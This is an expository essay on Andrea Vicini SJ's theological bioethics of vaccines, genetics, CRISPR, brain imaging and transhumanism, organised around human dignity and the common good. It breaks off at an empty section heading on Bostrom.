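# Andrea Vicini SJ on human dignity and the common good in the ethics of emerging technologies

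## What does Vicini mean by human dignity and the common good?

Andrea Vicini is an Italian Jesuit priest and physician who works in theological bioethics, which draws on religious and philosophical sources to study moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. Since the late 1990s he has written about new technologies, first human genetics, then neuroscience and human enhancement, and from 2020 artificial intelligence. His standards have changed little. He judges a technology by its effect on human dignity and the common good, and he pays particular attention to social justice and solidarity. He takes these ideas from Catholic social teaching, the Church's teaching on society, the economy and politics since 1891.

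Vicini trained as a doctor before becoming a theologian. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a medical degree from Bologna in 1986 and a specialisation in paediatrics in 1991. He took a doctorate at Boston College in 2000 with a dissertation on the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the human genetic code, and another in Naples in 2007 on genetic information and the common good. He published a book on the same theme, *Genetica umana e bene comune*, in 2008. He has held the Michael P. Walsh chair of bioethics at Boston College since 2019. Boston College lists him as chairperson of its theology department and co-chair of Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church, an international network of scholars.

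### The four standards

Human dignity is the worth every person has simply as a person. In Catholic thought it rests on the belief that God made human beings in God's own image, so people don't earn it, and they don't lose it by being ill, poor or unproductive. Vicini wrote the entry on the Catholic ethics of dignity, "Dignità umana", for an Italian encyclopedia of bioethics and law in 2011. *Global Health Unequal Distribution*, a discussion of health inequality from Saint Joseph's University, a Catholic university in Philadelphia, says that a person has this worth whether or not anyone else recognises it, and that respect for each life does not allow anyone to sacrifice one individual's interest for the benefit of the group.

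The standard Catholic definition of the common good comes from *Gaudium et spes*, which the world's Catholic bishops issued in 1965 at the Second Vatican Council. Section 26 defines the common good as the set of social conditions that let groups and their individual members reach their own fulfilment more fully and more easily. Salutati (2026), in *The common good*, calls it one of the cardinal principles of the Church's social doctrine. The term is easier to misread than human dignity, because in ordinary English it sounds like the benefit of the majority or some kind of total. A guide from the Catholic organisation Opus Dei (2019) explains why the common good is not a sum of private goods. It belongs to everyone and to each person, and it is indivisible because people can only attain it, increase it and look after it together. Immunity in a population is a decent example, since no one can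 buy a private share of it.

Vicini also wrote an encyclopedia entry on the common good, "O Bem Comum", for a Latin American online reference work in 2017, with a Spanish version in 2018. In his introduction to a volume on global health, *Global Public Health and the Promotion of the Common Good* (2021), he takes his definition from David Hollenbach, a fellow Jesuit and ethicist. Hollenbach describes "an ensemble of goods that embody the good of communion, love, and solidarity", always to a real but limited degree. His idea is fuller than the Council's because he counts relationships themselves among the goods, while *Gaudium et spes* speaks of conditions, such as working hospitals and courts, that people can use for many purposes. Health fits either definition, and Vicini includes it among Hollenbach's goods because it helps both individuals and societies flourish.

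Solidarity means a lasting commitment to the good of others, above all those who are worst off. Vicini ties it to the common good in *Papa Francesco, i vaccini e la salute globale* (2021), an essay for the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, by quoting Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the environment, *Laudato si'*. Francis writes that in a world with so many excluded people, the principle of the common good immediately becomes a call for solidarity and a "preferential option" for the poorest. In Catholic ethics, that term means giving priority to the needs of the people who have least.

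Social justice is the fair ordering of institutions, benefits and burdens, including who gets access to a technology. Vicini gives a good example in the same essay. Boston Medical Center, a 514-bed hospital that treats people whether or not they can pay, found that most of its costs came from emergency medicine and that homeless people and families kept returning to the emergency department. In 2017 the hospital put $6.5 million into housing. Vicini reports that these patients then needed fewer emergency visits and found it easier to work and go to school. The doctors had presumably been treating each patient properly, but the problem was how the city housed people. Vicini makes the same kind of argument about a whole society in *The Coronavirus Pandemic* (2022), where he describes COVID-19 as a social magnifying glass that made existing injustices worse, and looks for the causes in poverty,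 gender and racism.

### How the standards work together

The four standards have different roles. Dignity limits what anyone may do to a person. The common good concerns how a practice affects everybody, while justice and solidarity concern whoever has been left out. This scheme is a reconstruction. Vicini states most of its parts in the 2021 essays but does not set it out as a procedure.

Vicini comes closest to defining these terms at the end of his La Civiltà Cattolica essay, where he distinguishes two kinds of criteria that popes have used to judge scientific advances. Anthropological criteria test an advance against an understanding of the human person. Vicini's example is John Paul II's speech to transplant specialists in 2000, which considered whether doctors may declare death when all brain activity has totally and irreversibly ceased. The pope said the Church does not choose between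 scientific criteria of death, but compares the medical data with the Christian view of the person and looks for contradictions that could endanger human dignity. He found none, provided doctors apply the criterion scrupulously. Francis applied social criteria when he welcomed the science of COVID-19 vaccines because it could serve the health of all humanity. Vicini thinks moral judgement can draw on both kinds of criteria, for individual patients as well as for populations and the planet.

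Vicini himself also links the common good to justice. In the public health introduction, he writes that the common good requires a resolute effort to reduce the causes of unjust inequalities. It presupposes a right to health for every citizen, whatever their income, capabilities or working skills, and gives each person a duty to help promote health.

Vicini addresses cases where a government might mistreat a few people to benefit the rest by quoting Francis, who says that the common good presupposes respect for the person, with fundamental and inalienable rights. By that definition, a policy that fails to respect someone does not serve the common good, however many others gain from it. The definition rules out blatant mistreatment but is less helpful with quarantine, which restricts people without obviously degrading them. Vicini lists quarantine and limits on movement among the necessary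 public health measures, so he clearly does not regard every restriction of liberty as an offence against dignity, but the essay contains no rule for telling when a restriction goes too far.

### Vaccines and patents

COVID-19 vaccines are one technology to which these standards apply. In *Intellectual Property Protections and Profits Limit Global Vaccine Access* (2023), the American Public Health Association reports more than 580 million cases and 6.4 million deaths. It says companies such as Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, whose vaccines had proved highly effective, were unwilling to share patents and technologies to help other countries scale up production. According to the law article *Inequitable by Design*, about 49% of the world's population was fully vaccinated by the end of 2021, and most doses had gone to high- and upper-middle-income countries.

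Vicini wrote the La Civiltà Cattolica essay in the middle of this. He mostly presents and endorses Francis's position that, once scientists had checked the vaccines for safety and efficacy, everyone everywhere should have access to them, without patent constraints and with priority for the poorest. The common good is relevant because infection spreads between people. Vicini calls health a fragile, limited and shared good, and he criticises people who treat their own health as if it did not depend on anyone else's. Francis called vaccination "an act of love" for oneself, one's family and all peoples.

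In a speech that Vicini quotes at length, Francis connects dignity with how help is given. Remedies should reach people "with dignity, not as pitiful alms". Rich countries should share the science as well as its products, because products alone are only a temporary fix, and they should not base the plan on their own hurry to feel safer. On this view, a government that ships surplus doses abroad does something useful but still falls short if the receiving country remains as dependent as before.

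How far does this get anyone on patents? It gives a direction: share knowledge, and build up local capacity to use it. It does not amount to a patent policy. Vicini himself gives several causes for the slow rollout in the global South, among them supply, distribution strategies, the state of health facilities and the way authorities inform and involve local communities. Waiving a patent would not fix most of those. The essay also leaves out the question a drug company would raise first, which is who pays for the next vaccine if nobody can profit from this one. (Vicini gave patents a short article of their own, "Salute Globale e Brevetti", in March 2022.)

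### Does dignity add anything to respect for autonomy?

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the British Medical Journal in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept. In her view, appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either slogans or vague restatements of more precise principles. They mean no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy, which includes getting informed consent, protecting confidentiality, and avoiding discrimination and abuse. On this view, ethicists could stop using the word without losing anything.

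Vicini does not answer Macklin in the vaccine essay, so a reply has to draw on what he says there and on the work of others in his field. The passage about alms is a useful test. Suppose a poor country freely accepts donated vaccines and each patient consents to the injection. Nobody has overridden anyone's choice, but Francis still thinks the donors may have done something wrong, and his complaint is at least intelligible. Vicini's right to health similarly applies to people regardless of their capabilities, including newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who have little or no autonomy for a doctor to respect.

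Other Catholic thinkers make the relation between the two ideas more exact. *Naturaleza humana y ley natural* (Cahill and Haker 2010) introduces an issue of the theological journal *Concilium* on natural law, which includes an essay by Vicini. In the same issue, Eberhard Schockenhoff reads Thomas Aquinas through Kant and treats dignity as covering the basic conditions of moral action, including autonomy, freedom and human goods. Kenneth Himes argues that torture is a more radical attack on the person than murder because the torturer breaks a person's integrity and forces victims to cooperate in their own violation.

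These arguments work fairly well against the claim that dignity means only autonomy. They work less well against Macklin's full formula, which also mentions respect for persons. A defender of Macklin can say that humiliating a recipient, neglecting a newborn and torturing a prisoner all fail to respect persons, and that the word "dignity" still adds nothing. The disagreement is then about why persons deserve respect. In Vicini's tradition, they deserve it because they are made in the image of God, but only a believer will accept that reason.

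### Can a pluralist society agree on a common good?

People in modern societies disagree about religion and about what makes a life go well, so they may be unable to share one account of the good. The history of the common good adds to this doubt. Michelini, a philosopher who asks whether public ethics can recover the concept, concedes that the project may look strange because Catholic thinkers originally designed the concept for agrarian and sacral societies. Groppa, in *Una relectura de la noción de bien común*, notes that people often use the term vaguely, and that many authors would abandon it because they think it depends on a metaphysics that nobody will revive. Groppa tries to reinterpret it instead.

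Vicini takes this worry seriously. In the public health introduction, he denies that promoting health as a common good means imposing a vision chosen by dominant powers or pursuing a "disembodied perfection", which is the mistake he sees in eugenics. He says that health leaves room for the limitations and disabilities that come with human life, and that a true understanding of the common good has to include people on the margins as participants. This understanding draws on both Christian faith and rational reflection on human experience, which people share whatever their religion or culture. In his view, anyone can see that health is good and that everyone has a stake in it.

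In a 2010 essay in *Concilium*, Vicini considers whether reason can do this. Natural law is the theory that people can work out basic moral norms by reasoning about human nature and the goods people seek. Its critics, as Cahill and Haker summarise them, object that it has a Eurocentric and patriarchal bias, that its universalism is abstract, and that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is". Vicini examines the International Theological Commission's *In Search of a Universal Ethic* (2009), a Vatican document that begins with convergences among the world's wisdom traditions and religions. The commission holds that reason can discover basic human inclinations, that these give rise to objective moral precepts, and that such precepts appear in all cultures.

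Vicini is only partly persuaded. By Cahill and Haker's account, he finds the commission's method inductive, meaning that it builds from experience, but thinks it should have drawn on contemporary authors of international standing. He also points out that the commission keeps to social and political questions, while Church authorities use natural law in bioethics and in sexual and gender ethics as well, and he asks where the inductive method is in those areas. He also asks what a universal ethic implies in practice if specific norms originate in culture, as the commission admits. Even so, he values the document as an invitation to search for the truth with other traditions. In 2012 he published a longer article, "La loi morale naturelle", on natural law in international bioethics.

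Natural law gives Vicini a reason to expect agreement, and he acknowledges its gaps, but it has a further weakness as a common language. *Natural law and universal ethics* observes that natural law is now rarely invoked outside limited circles, especially Catholic ones, even though talk of a global ethic has become common. Better evidence for the agreement Vicini expects comes from people who do not use the theory. In *Reflecting on ethical values of Global Health*, Fortes (2015) reviewed scientific papers and documents from multilateral agencies and found discussions of social justice, equity and solidarity, and defences of global health as a universal public good. These values are close to Vicini's list, though they support the Council's definition, which refers to social conditions, much more than Hollenbach's language of communion and love.

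Agreement was harder to find among the public during the pandemic than among experts and agencies. In the introduction Vicini hopes that his simple statements about health are "shared across cultures". In the La Civiltà Cattolica essay, later the same year, he describes families split over vaccination, people who believe the injections contain computer chips, and a public for whom health has become a private possession or a party-political cause. Repeated appeals from the pope, scientists and politicians had not changed their minds. Vicini proposes patient and respectful dialogue in which everyone tests their own version of the truth. He supports this with the Gospel of John, where the truth is a person, Jesus Christ, whom nobody can possess.

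## How did human genetics shape the framework?

Vicini developed these standards in his work on human genetics, about twenty years before he applied them to vaccines. The earliest piece on the subject in his list of publications is "The Use of Genetic Information: Autonomy and the Common Good", a nine-page chapter in a 1999 legal collection on privacy and the American constitution. A genetic record contains information about a person's parents, siblings and children as well as the person. Some of these relatives may want to know it, and others may not want anyone to know it. Privacy lawyers' usual rule, that the person decides who may see a record, therefore works badly for genetic records.

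Vicini's Boston College dissertation, *The Ethics of Genetic Technology: Knowledge, the Common Good, and Healing*, used the Human Genome Project as its case. He finished it in December 2000, six months after scientists announced a first draft of the human sequence. The project is a good test for an idea like the common good because governments and charities paid for it and its scientists put their data online for anyone to use, while a private company, Celera, raced them and hoped to sell access to its own version. Vicini (2020) recalled in *Reflecting on CRISPR Gene Editing* that people expected the sequence to lead to cures, but gene therapy disappointed, and the first trials stopped after a few patients died in the United States and France.

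Vicini wrote two more theses. The first, written in 2001 for a further degree at the Weston Jesuit School of Theology, was on metaphors, critiques and biblical insights in genetics. The subtitle of the second, his 2007 Naples thesis, included the phrase "a critical promotion of the common good". Between the two, he published on stem cells, assisted procreation and what he called liberal genetics. By the time he wrote the book, he had been working on these questions for nearly a decade.

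### The book of 2008

*Genetica umana e bene comune* (2008) is a long book, with a bibliography of more than seventy pages. The bookseller Libreria Coletti describes it as having three parts, all set against the moral background of the search for the common good, "a good of all and for all". A Brazilian publisher released a Portuguese translation in 2011.

In the first part, Vicini traces the history of the common good and interprets its main turning points. He had a practical reason to begin there, since a concept that theologians designed for farming societies does not obviously apply to a DNA database. The formula "of all and for all" can naturally be read as two separate requirements. A good is "of all" if everyone shares in making and owning it, and "for all" if its benefits reach everyone. The public genome sequence meets the first requirement fairly well, but it meets the second only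 if people can get the medicine that eventually results from it.

The second part deals with genetic information at increasing scale. Vicini starts from one genetic disease, moves to the Genome Project, and then takes up testing and screening. Doctors test individuals who have some reason to ask, such as a sick relative, whereas a health service offers screening to a whole population, most of whom had never thought about it. Vicini then tries the principle of the common good against these problems, the political and economic choices of governments and companies, and the work of other ethicists. So the "critical" in his thesis subtitle seems to cover both judging genetics by the common good and testing whether that standard is useful.

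In the third part, which is more unusual for a Catholic moral theologian, Vicini draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault to analyse the metaphors people use for advances in genetics. Foucault used the term "biopower" for power that works by measuring, classifying and managing bodies and populations. Older rulers showed their power mainly by threatening to kill, but Foucault thought modern states also keep people alive and healthy, through means such as birth statistics, hygiene campaigns and medical norms. People learn which category they belong to and adjust their own behaviour without anyone having to threaten them.

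In writing about genetic screening, Vicini connects biopower with the idea of a "genetic self", the definition of disease and the practice of medicine. A person who learns that she carries a risky variant may start to think of herself as a carrier and arrange her life around it. She may also become a patient years before she has a symptom, or without ever having one, which makes it hard to say what counts as a disease. Calling the genome a "blueprint" or a "book of life" encourages people to identify with their genes, because it suggests that a geneticist who reads the genome has found out who somebody really is.

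Foucault's account of biopower fits awkwardly with the common good, because Vicini wants public institutions to promote everyone's health and Foucault's examples of biopower include those institutions. Foucault is also a poor guide to when such power is wrong. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser complained that he describes power in terms that sound critical but offers no standard for criticising it. Vicini has standards, and human dignity is the obvious one to use here. The two halves of the book arguably need each other for that reason. Foucault makes a theologian more suspicious of well-intentioned health programmes, and the theologian can explain the purpose of that suspicion. Vicini returned to biopower in a short 2010 article, "Biopotere", and later applied the idea to artificial intelligence.

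Carlotti (2008), a Salesian moral theologian, wrote a ten-page review of the book in the Italian journal *Rassegna di teologia*. Vicini reviewed two of Carlotti's books in 2011.

### One genetic test, several interested parties

Suppose a 40-year-old woman tests positive for a variant of the BRCA1 gene that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. This case is not Vicini's, but it is the kind of problem he discusses in the second part of his book.

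An ethic of individual consent covers much of this. After someone explains what the result could mean, the woman decides whether to take the test, whether to hear the result, and whether to have extra scans or preventive surgery. Vicini values all of this, and in his 2020 article he credits the principle of respect for autonomy with establishing informed consent and containing the paternalism that used to dominate medicine.

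The woman's sister has a one in two chance of carrying the same variant. Under the principle of consent, the woman is clearly free to keep the result from her. But the sister never agreed to remain ignorant of something that might save her life, so her autonomy is at stake too. On a common good view, the information concerned the whole family from the start, and the woman has a duty to pass it on. It doesn't follow that her doctor may tell the sister against the woman's wishes. Confidentiality is also a good that everyone relies on, because people who distrust clinics will avoid being tested.

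A life insurer might ask for a customer's genetic test result before selling her a policy. She can refuse, but if that means going without cover, her consent means little. A US federal law of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using such results against people, but it doesn't apply to life insurance. From the standpoint of the common good, the question is whether the rules should let insurers charge people more for genes they did not choose. Insurers can reasonably reply that if customers know their risks and the company does not, people at high risk will buy more cover and everyone's premiums will go up. That problem largely disappears when everybody has to join, as in a national health system, but it is much harder to avoid in voluntary life insurance. Someone committed to the common good would still need figures on how large the effect is.

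The public health service has an interest in offering testing to the woman's relatives, which can prevent some cancers, and in adding her result to a database. Laboratories need such databases because they interpret rare variants by comparing many people. Her own result was useful only because thousands of strangers had shared theirs. Patients of non-European ancestry more often get an "uncertain" result because the databases contain fewer people of similar ancestry. The common good adds most to consent here, since it gives the woman a reason to contribute her data and the health service a duty to fill the gaps.

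Foucault's worry also applies to the health service more than to anyone else in the example. A service that keeps a register of carriers and sends them reminders is classifying and managing people, however kindly. An offer of surgery can slowly become an expectation, until a woman who declines looks irresponsible. Requiring her consent then protects her, so the common good cannot simply replace consent.

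### From reading genes to changing them

By 2020 scientists could change genes as well as read them. CRISPR-Cas9, a tool adapted from a system bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, lets researchers cut DNA at a chosen place and then remove, add or alter a section. Vicini wrote about CRISPR-Cas9 for *Health Progress*, the magazine of the Catholic Health Association of the United States, then for *La Civiltà Cattolica* in 2021 and for the American Christian magazine *Sojourners* in 2022.

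Vicini does not object to genetic modification in itself. Religious critics often accuse genetic engineers of "playing God", and he answers by citing theologians who read the phrase more generously. Allen Verhey and Cynthia Crysdale take it as a call to responsibility, while Karl Rahner and Philip Hefner describe human beings as "co-creators" who use a power God gave them. The moral judgment then depends on who is acting, for what purpose, by what means and with what foreseeable results.

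His judgement on treating patients changed with the evidence. Somatic editing alters cells that play no part in reproduction, so the changes end with the patient. In early 2020 Vicini thought CRISPR was promising but too imprecise for safe clinical trials, because it could cut similar-looking DNA in the wrong place, although doctors had already treated the first patients with inherited blood disorders in 2019. A year later, in *Correggere il genoma con Crispr*, his article for La Civiltà Cattolica, he noted the first clinical successes and the Nobel Prize for the technique's inventors.

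In *Is Gene Editing a Blessing or a Curse?*, Vicini (2022) cites later, much better results that two companies, CRISPR Therapeutics and Vertex, had announced at a conference that June. They had treated 44 patients with beta thalassaemia, an inherited disorder in which the body makes too little haemoglobin, and 42 no longer needed blood transfusions. None of the 31 patients treated for sickle cell disease still had the attacks of pain that often put people in hospital. These were company announcements about small groups, with no comparison group. Still, people who depend on transfusions don't normally stop needing them, so the result in 42 of 44 patients is hard to attribute to chance.

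Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos, and later generations inherit the changes. In 2020 Vicini wrote that prudence and the duty to protect the most vulnerable and future generations should lead to "critical examination" of any such experiment. One example he gives of work done without proper scientific and ethical supervision is that of the Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited human embryos. Vicini's position is milder than official Catholic teaching. In *Dignitas personae* (2008), the Vatican's doctrinal office judged germline therapy, in its current state, to be morally illicit in all its forms.

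Vicini's mild position leaves a gap because his reasons concern risk, which can fall. If both parents have beta thalassaemia, all their children will inherit it, and choosing among embryos won't help. His reasons don't settle whether it would be wrong to edit an embryo for them once the method was safe. Vicini sets out two Protestant answers to the general problem but does not choose between them. Ted Peters compares new biotechnology to a yellow traffic light and would proceed with care. Gilbert Meilaender asks whether some research should be ruled out whatever its benefits.

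Vicini knew of at least one argument that does not depend on risk. In 2003 he had published a 21-page article under nearly the same title as the Italian edition of Jürgen Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature*. In that book Habermas, a secular philosopher, argues that people whose parents designed their genes could no longer see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives. The 2020 article does not include this kind of argument, and it gives no firm reason to rule out germline editing that is safe.

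Vicini writes less in these articles about enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what health requires. In 2020 he lists it among the concerns about CRISPR and notes that it could involve either somatic or germline cells. In 2021 he treats two distinctions as basic, one between therapy and enhancement and the other between adult cells and embryos.

That line is harder to draw than the usual metaphors imply. Although Vicini had earlier written about metaphors, he introduces gene editing in the 2020 article by comparing it to a writer correcting spelling mistakes, and the Italian title of 2021 means "correcting the genome with CRISPR". The blood treatment leaves the original mutation in place, and patients can still pass it on. It works by making patients produce more fetal haemoglobin, a form of the protein that normally declines after birth, according to the US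 drug regulator, the FDA (2026). Doctors change a healthy stretch of DNA to make up for a faulty one, and this counts as therapy because of their aim, regardless of the edited sequence. Later in the 2020 article, Vicini corrects the metaphor by pointing out that RNA and the cell's environment also regulate what genes do.

### Who gets the treatment?

Vicini's main argument about CRISPR concerns access. He begins by observing that a biotechnology might be a blessing for people who can use it and a curse for those it excludes. The standard American bioethics textbook, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, defines justice as giving each person their due. For Vicini, justice also includes care for the less well off, stronger health systems in every country and action on the social causes of illness, including racial inequities. He writes that promoting health takes more than editing genes to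 eliminate diseases. Vicini never uses the phrase "common good" in the article and argues from social justice instead.

The treatment he cited in 2022 is now a licensed medicine called Casgevy, so readers can check his argument against what happened. Britain was the first to approve it, in November 2023, for patients aged 12 and over (Bone 2026, *MHRA extends approval for gene-editing therapy to patients aged five years*). In July 2026 the FDA lowered the American age limit from 12 to 2. In October Britain's regulator, the MHRA, extended its approval to children aged five and over (MHRA 2026). NHS England has agreed to pay for treating eligible children (Pinching 2026, *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use*).

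Vertex set an American list price of $2.2 million per patient when it launched the drug. The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $99 million, nearly six times that of a year earlier. At the launch price, that would pay for about 45 patients, or somewhat more if health systems negotiated discounts. Vicini says about 100,000 Americans have sickle cell disease, and its burden is heaviest in sub-Saharan Africa. He says beta thalassaemia occurs mainly in Southeast Asia and Africa, though it is also common around the Mediterranean, including in Italy.

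So far, Vicini's concern looks justified. The first approvals came from Britain, Bahrain, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the European Union, none of which are in the region with the most sickle cell disease. England's agreement also supports him in a more hopeful way, because a public health service can remove price from a family's decision.

Price is only one barrier to using Casgevy. Doctors have to collect the patient's blood stem cells, send them away for editing, and then give full myeloablative conditioning, a harsh treatment that clears out the bone marrow before the edited cells go back in. The drugs can leave a patient infertile, and a two-year-old cannot consent to that, so the parents have to decide. The procedure also requires a hospital that can do transplants, so even if Vertex gave Casgevy away, most hospitals in the poorest countries couldn't use it. This is good evidence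 for Vicini's claim that justice requires stronger health systems as well as new therapies.

The word "curse" is harder to defend. Curing a child in London does not make a child in Lagos worse off, and withholding the cure would help neither. Exclusion does harm if expensive therapies draw money and staff away from cheaper care. For sickle cell disease, cheaper care includes newborn screening, penicillin for small children, and hydroxyurea, an old drug that reduces the attacks of pain. Vicini's preference for public health suggests that a poor country should pay for these first. He gives no rule for how a health ministry should divide its budget between this care and a cure for a few patients, or for how much money richer countries owe towards either.

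Some of these obstacles may not last. CRISPR Therapeutics is also developing CTX310, a treatment for cardiovascular disease that edits liver cells inside the body, with no transplant. If researchers can edit blood stem cells the same way, patients could avoid the conditioning, and ordinary hospitals might be able to treat them. Price would then be a much larger part of the remaining problem.

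## How does Vicini judge neuroscience and human enhancement?

Vicini's work on the brain began with patients who cannot say what they want and whose doctors may not know whether they are aware of anything. He spoke about them at Boston College in March 2011 and published an article, *Imaging in Severe Disorders of Consciousness*, in 2012.

### Finding awareness in a scanner

Some people who survive a severe brain injury sleep, wake and open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this a vegetative state. Patients in a minimally conscious state show small, inconsistent signs, such as following an object with their eyes. Bedside tests depend on movement, so a patient who understands everything but cannot move will fail them.

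Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) offers a way round this. The scanner tracks blood flow, which increases in parts of the brain that are working harder. Researchers ask the patient to imagine playing tennis, then to rest, then to imagine it again. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates an area involved in planning movement, and imagining a walk around the house activates a different one. If the expected area becomes active on request and stays active until the researchers say to rest, the patient has very probably understood the instruction and chosen to follow it.

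The reading list for Vicini's talk, in the Boisi Center's *New Imaging Technologies at the End of Life* (2011), includes the best-known study of this kind, *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010). In it, Martin Monti and colleagues put the rate of misdiagnosis at about 40%. They scanned 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège and found five who could control their brain activity on request. Four of those five had been diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. One patient answered yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis for one answer and a walk for the other, though nobody could communicate with that patient at the bedside.

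Five patients is not many, but there is now a much larger study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024). It collected data on 353 adults at six centres, using fMRI, EEG (which records the brain's electrical activity) or both. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) responded in the tests. About half of those 60 had already shown some other sign of awareness at the bedside. Among patients diagnosed as vegetative or in a coma, the study's percentages imply that roughly one in five responded, which is still more than the "few" in the abstract of Vicini's article. This is not a reliable estimate for all such patients, though, because the centres did not recruit a random sample and their rates ranged from 2% to 45%.

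A negative result means much less than a positive one. Another 112 people in the study could visibly follow commands, and only 43 of them passed the fMRI or EEG test. In a 2011 interview with the Boisi Center, Vicini warned that fMRI produced many false negatives and false positives. He was right about the false negatives. Bodien and colleagues used strict statistical thresholds to keep false positives rare, and accepted that they would miss some conscious patients. Vicini also hoped that doctors would one day combine fMRI with EEG. Patients tested with both were more likely to show hidden awareness, but the two methods agreed little better than chance.

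### Care in a relational key

In his article, Vicini proposes "relationality" as a way to think about consciousness, identity and care. In the Boisi Center interview, he says that Christian tradition sees people as "relational persons, not isolated individuals", and that caring relationships strengthen a person's consciousness and identity. In practice, doctors should consider the patient's family and circumstances as well as the scan. According to the Boisi Center's summary of the talk, he wanted a care plan that suits both patient and family, including care outside the hospital.

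On Vicini's view, a young man who has not responded to anyone in the year since a motorcycle crash is still somebody's son, even if a brain scan finds no sign of awareness. His parents can tell the nurses what he liked and how he would want to be treated. If his identity consisted only of the memories and choices in his head, there might seem to be nobody left to care for. The scans also have a high rate of false negatives, which is another good reason not to give up on him.

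Vicini's word "strengthened" suggests that relationships support an identity the patient already has. The stronger claim, that relationships make someone a person, would contradict his own account of dignity, because a patient with no visitors would then be less of a person. He offers no figures in the interview on whether relationships also help patients recover consciousness.

Caring for these patients does not always mean keeping them alive. Vicini says that life is a good to protect, but "not an absolute good". In Catholic teaching, patients may decline treatment that is too burdensome or disproportionate, and may consider the burden on their family. Quality of life is also a criterion, but not the only one, and he says that using it to argue for euthanasia is highly problematic according to official teaching.

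These criteria are hard to apply here because they depend on the patient weighing the burdens. Vicini hoped that scanners would eventually let doctors ask these patients what they want, though in 2011 he called that goal "far-fetched". It still looks distant, since making an informed decision to stop life support takes far more than answering a simple factual question correctly. Until then, relatives usually have to speak for the patient, and they also carry much of the burden. Vicini's standard of dignity should limit how they use that power. Their exhaustion does not make the patient's life worth less, though it is a reason to give them more help.

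Vicini's list of publications shows that he has continued to write about the brain, with an article on neuroscience and bioethics in 2014, a chapter on neuroscience and theological bioethics in 2022, and an essay called "Freedom and Its Limits", planned for 2024. The usual worry about freedom is that if brain activity causes people's choices, nobody is really responsible for them. In the scanner studies, brain activity is instead evidence that a patient decided to cooperate. This evidence doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because a decision with a physical cause would look the same on the scan, but it may be enough to determine whether a patient can have a say in treatment.

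### What makes a body a cyborg?

Unlike brain scanners, some devices become part of the person who uses them. Vicini and Brazal (2015) discuss these devices and the hopes people attach to them in *Longing for Transcendence*. Agnes Brazal is a theologian in the Philippines who works on feminist theology and the ethics of digital technology.

"Cyborg" is short for "cybernetic organism", a hybrid of machine and living body. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word in 1960 for people whose bodies engineers would alter for space travel. It often refers to people with implants, but Vicini and Brazal also use it more broadly. They cite the philosopher Don Ihde, who argues that people can experience the world through a tool, and that the tool can become part of their body and identity. A mobile phone arguably does both. By that standard most adults are already cyborgs, so calling someone a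 cyborg doesn't show whether the device they use is good or bad.

The American theorist Donna Haraway hoped that the cyborg would weaken old boundaries, including the one between male and female, but also feared new forms of domination. Vicini and Brazal share this fear. They point out that only 39% of the world's population was online in 2013, that women in developing countries were nearly 25% less likely than men to use the internet, and that racism and sexual exploitation had moved online.

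They then turn to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They describe the "transhuman" as a passing stage that leads to the "posthuman", so people often treat the two words as synonyms. The change would come with the "singularity", when artificial intelligence exceeds human intellectual capacity and escapes human control.

Many scholars use "posthumanism" differently, for views that question fixed borders between humans, machines and other beings. In 2021 Vicini published an article on posthumanism in popular culture in an issue of *Concilium* that also included essays by Butler, Sorgner and Elaine Graham. Graham's essay describes "critical posthumanism" as an examination of how the modern West separated nature, humanity and technology. A person can examine that separation without wanting to live forever. Vicini and Brazal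 note that Haraway, for example, dislikes the dream of escaping the body. Their 2015 objections to posthumanists therefore apply mainly to transhumanists.

Vicini is more generous toward posthumanism in his 2021 article. According to the abstract, he still warns about escapism, unquestioned trust in technology and the loss of bodily and social life, but he also credits posthumanism with making it possible to question parts of humanism.

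### The promise of immortality

Vicini and Brazal do not object to pacemakers, cochlear implants or artificial hips. With training and psychological support, people can accept such devices as part of their bodies and remain themselves. They also doubt that the usual distinction between therapy and enhancement helps much in arguing against transhumanism, because transhumanists don't care whether a technology counts as one or the other. The distinction can also be blurry. Vicini and Brazal cite work by James Keenan, another Jesuit ethicist, on American military research into artificial limbs, which helps wounded veterans and might also produce "supersoldiers".

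Vicini and Brazal reject the kind of future that the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts, in which people become software and avoid death by making frequent backups. They think this vision treats technology as good in itself and holds that people must do whatever it makes possible. In their view, it also assumes that the body is endlessly malleable, and that individuals answer to nobody else for what they do with their bodies, including how they die. They call this last attitude an "ethics of control".

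Their deeper objection is that a person is not a pattern of information that a computer could decode and run on other hardware. They don't use a familiar puzzle that supports this objection. If a machine copied someone's mind without harming the original, the original person would still be there and would still die. A defender of uploading could reply that only memory and character connect anyone to the person they were yesterday, so a copy with both has as good a claim as anyone to be the same person.

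Vicini and Brazal propose replacing Kurzweil's picture with the "Body of Christ", an image that covers Jesus's own body, the Eucharist, the church and the final state of creation. In John's Gospel the risen Jesus still has his wounds, which they read as a sign of continuing solidarity with people who suffer. The Eucharist shows that material things can carry the sacred, and Vicini and Brazal extend this to things people make, so that the Spirit of Christ could animate even a cyborg. Paul criticised rich Christians in Corinth for eating and getting drunk at the Lord's Supper while others went hungry, and they compare this with the gap between people who have internet access and people who don't.

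This position is friendlier to technology than one might expect. They don't defend suffering, which they say is not in itself God's will, but they object to people who try to escape it and leave others behind in it. Their evidence about public attitudes is weaker. They open with *Transcendence*, a 2014 film about a scientist whose wife uploads his mind to a computer, and treat its box-office failure as a sign that people are wary of such technology, though films fail for many reasons.

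### Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity

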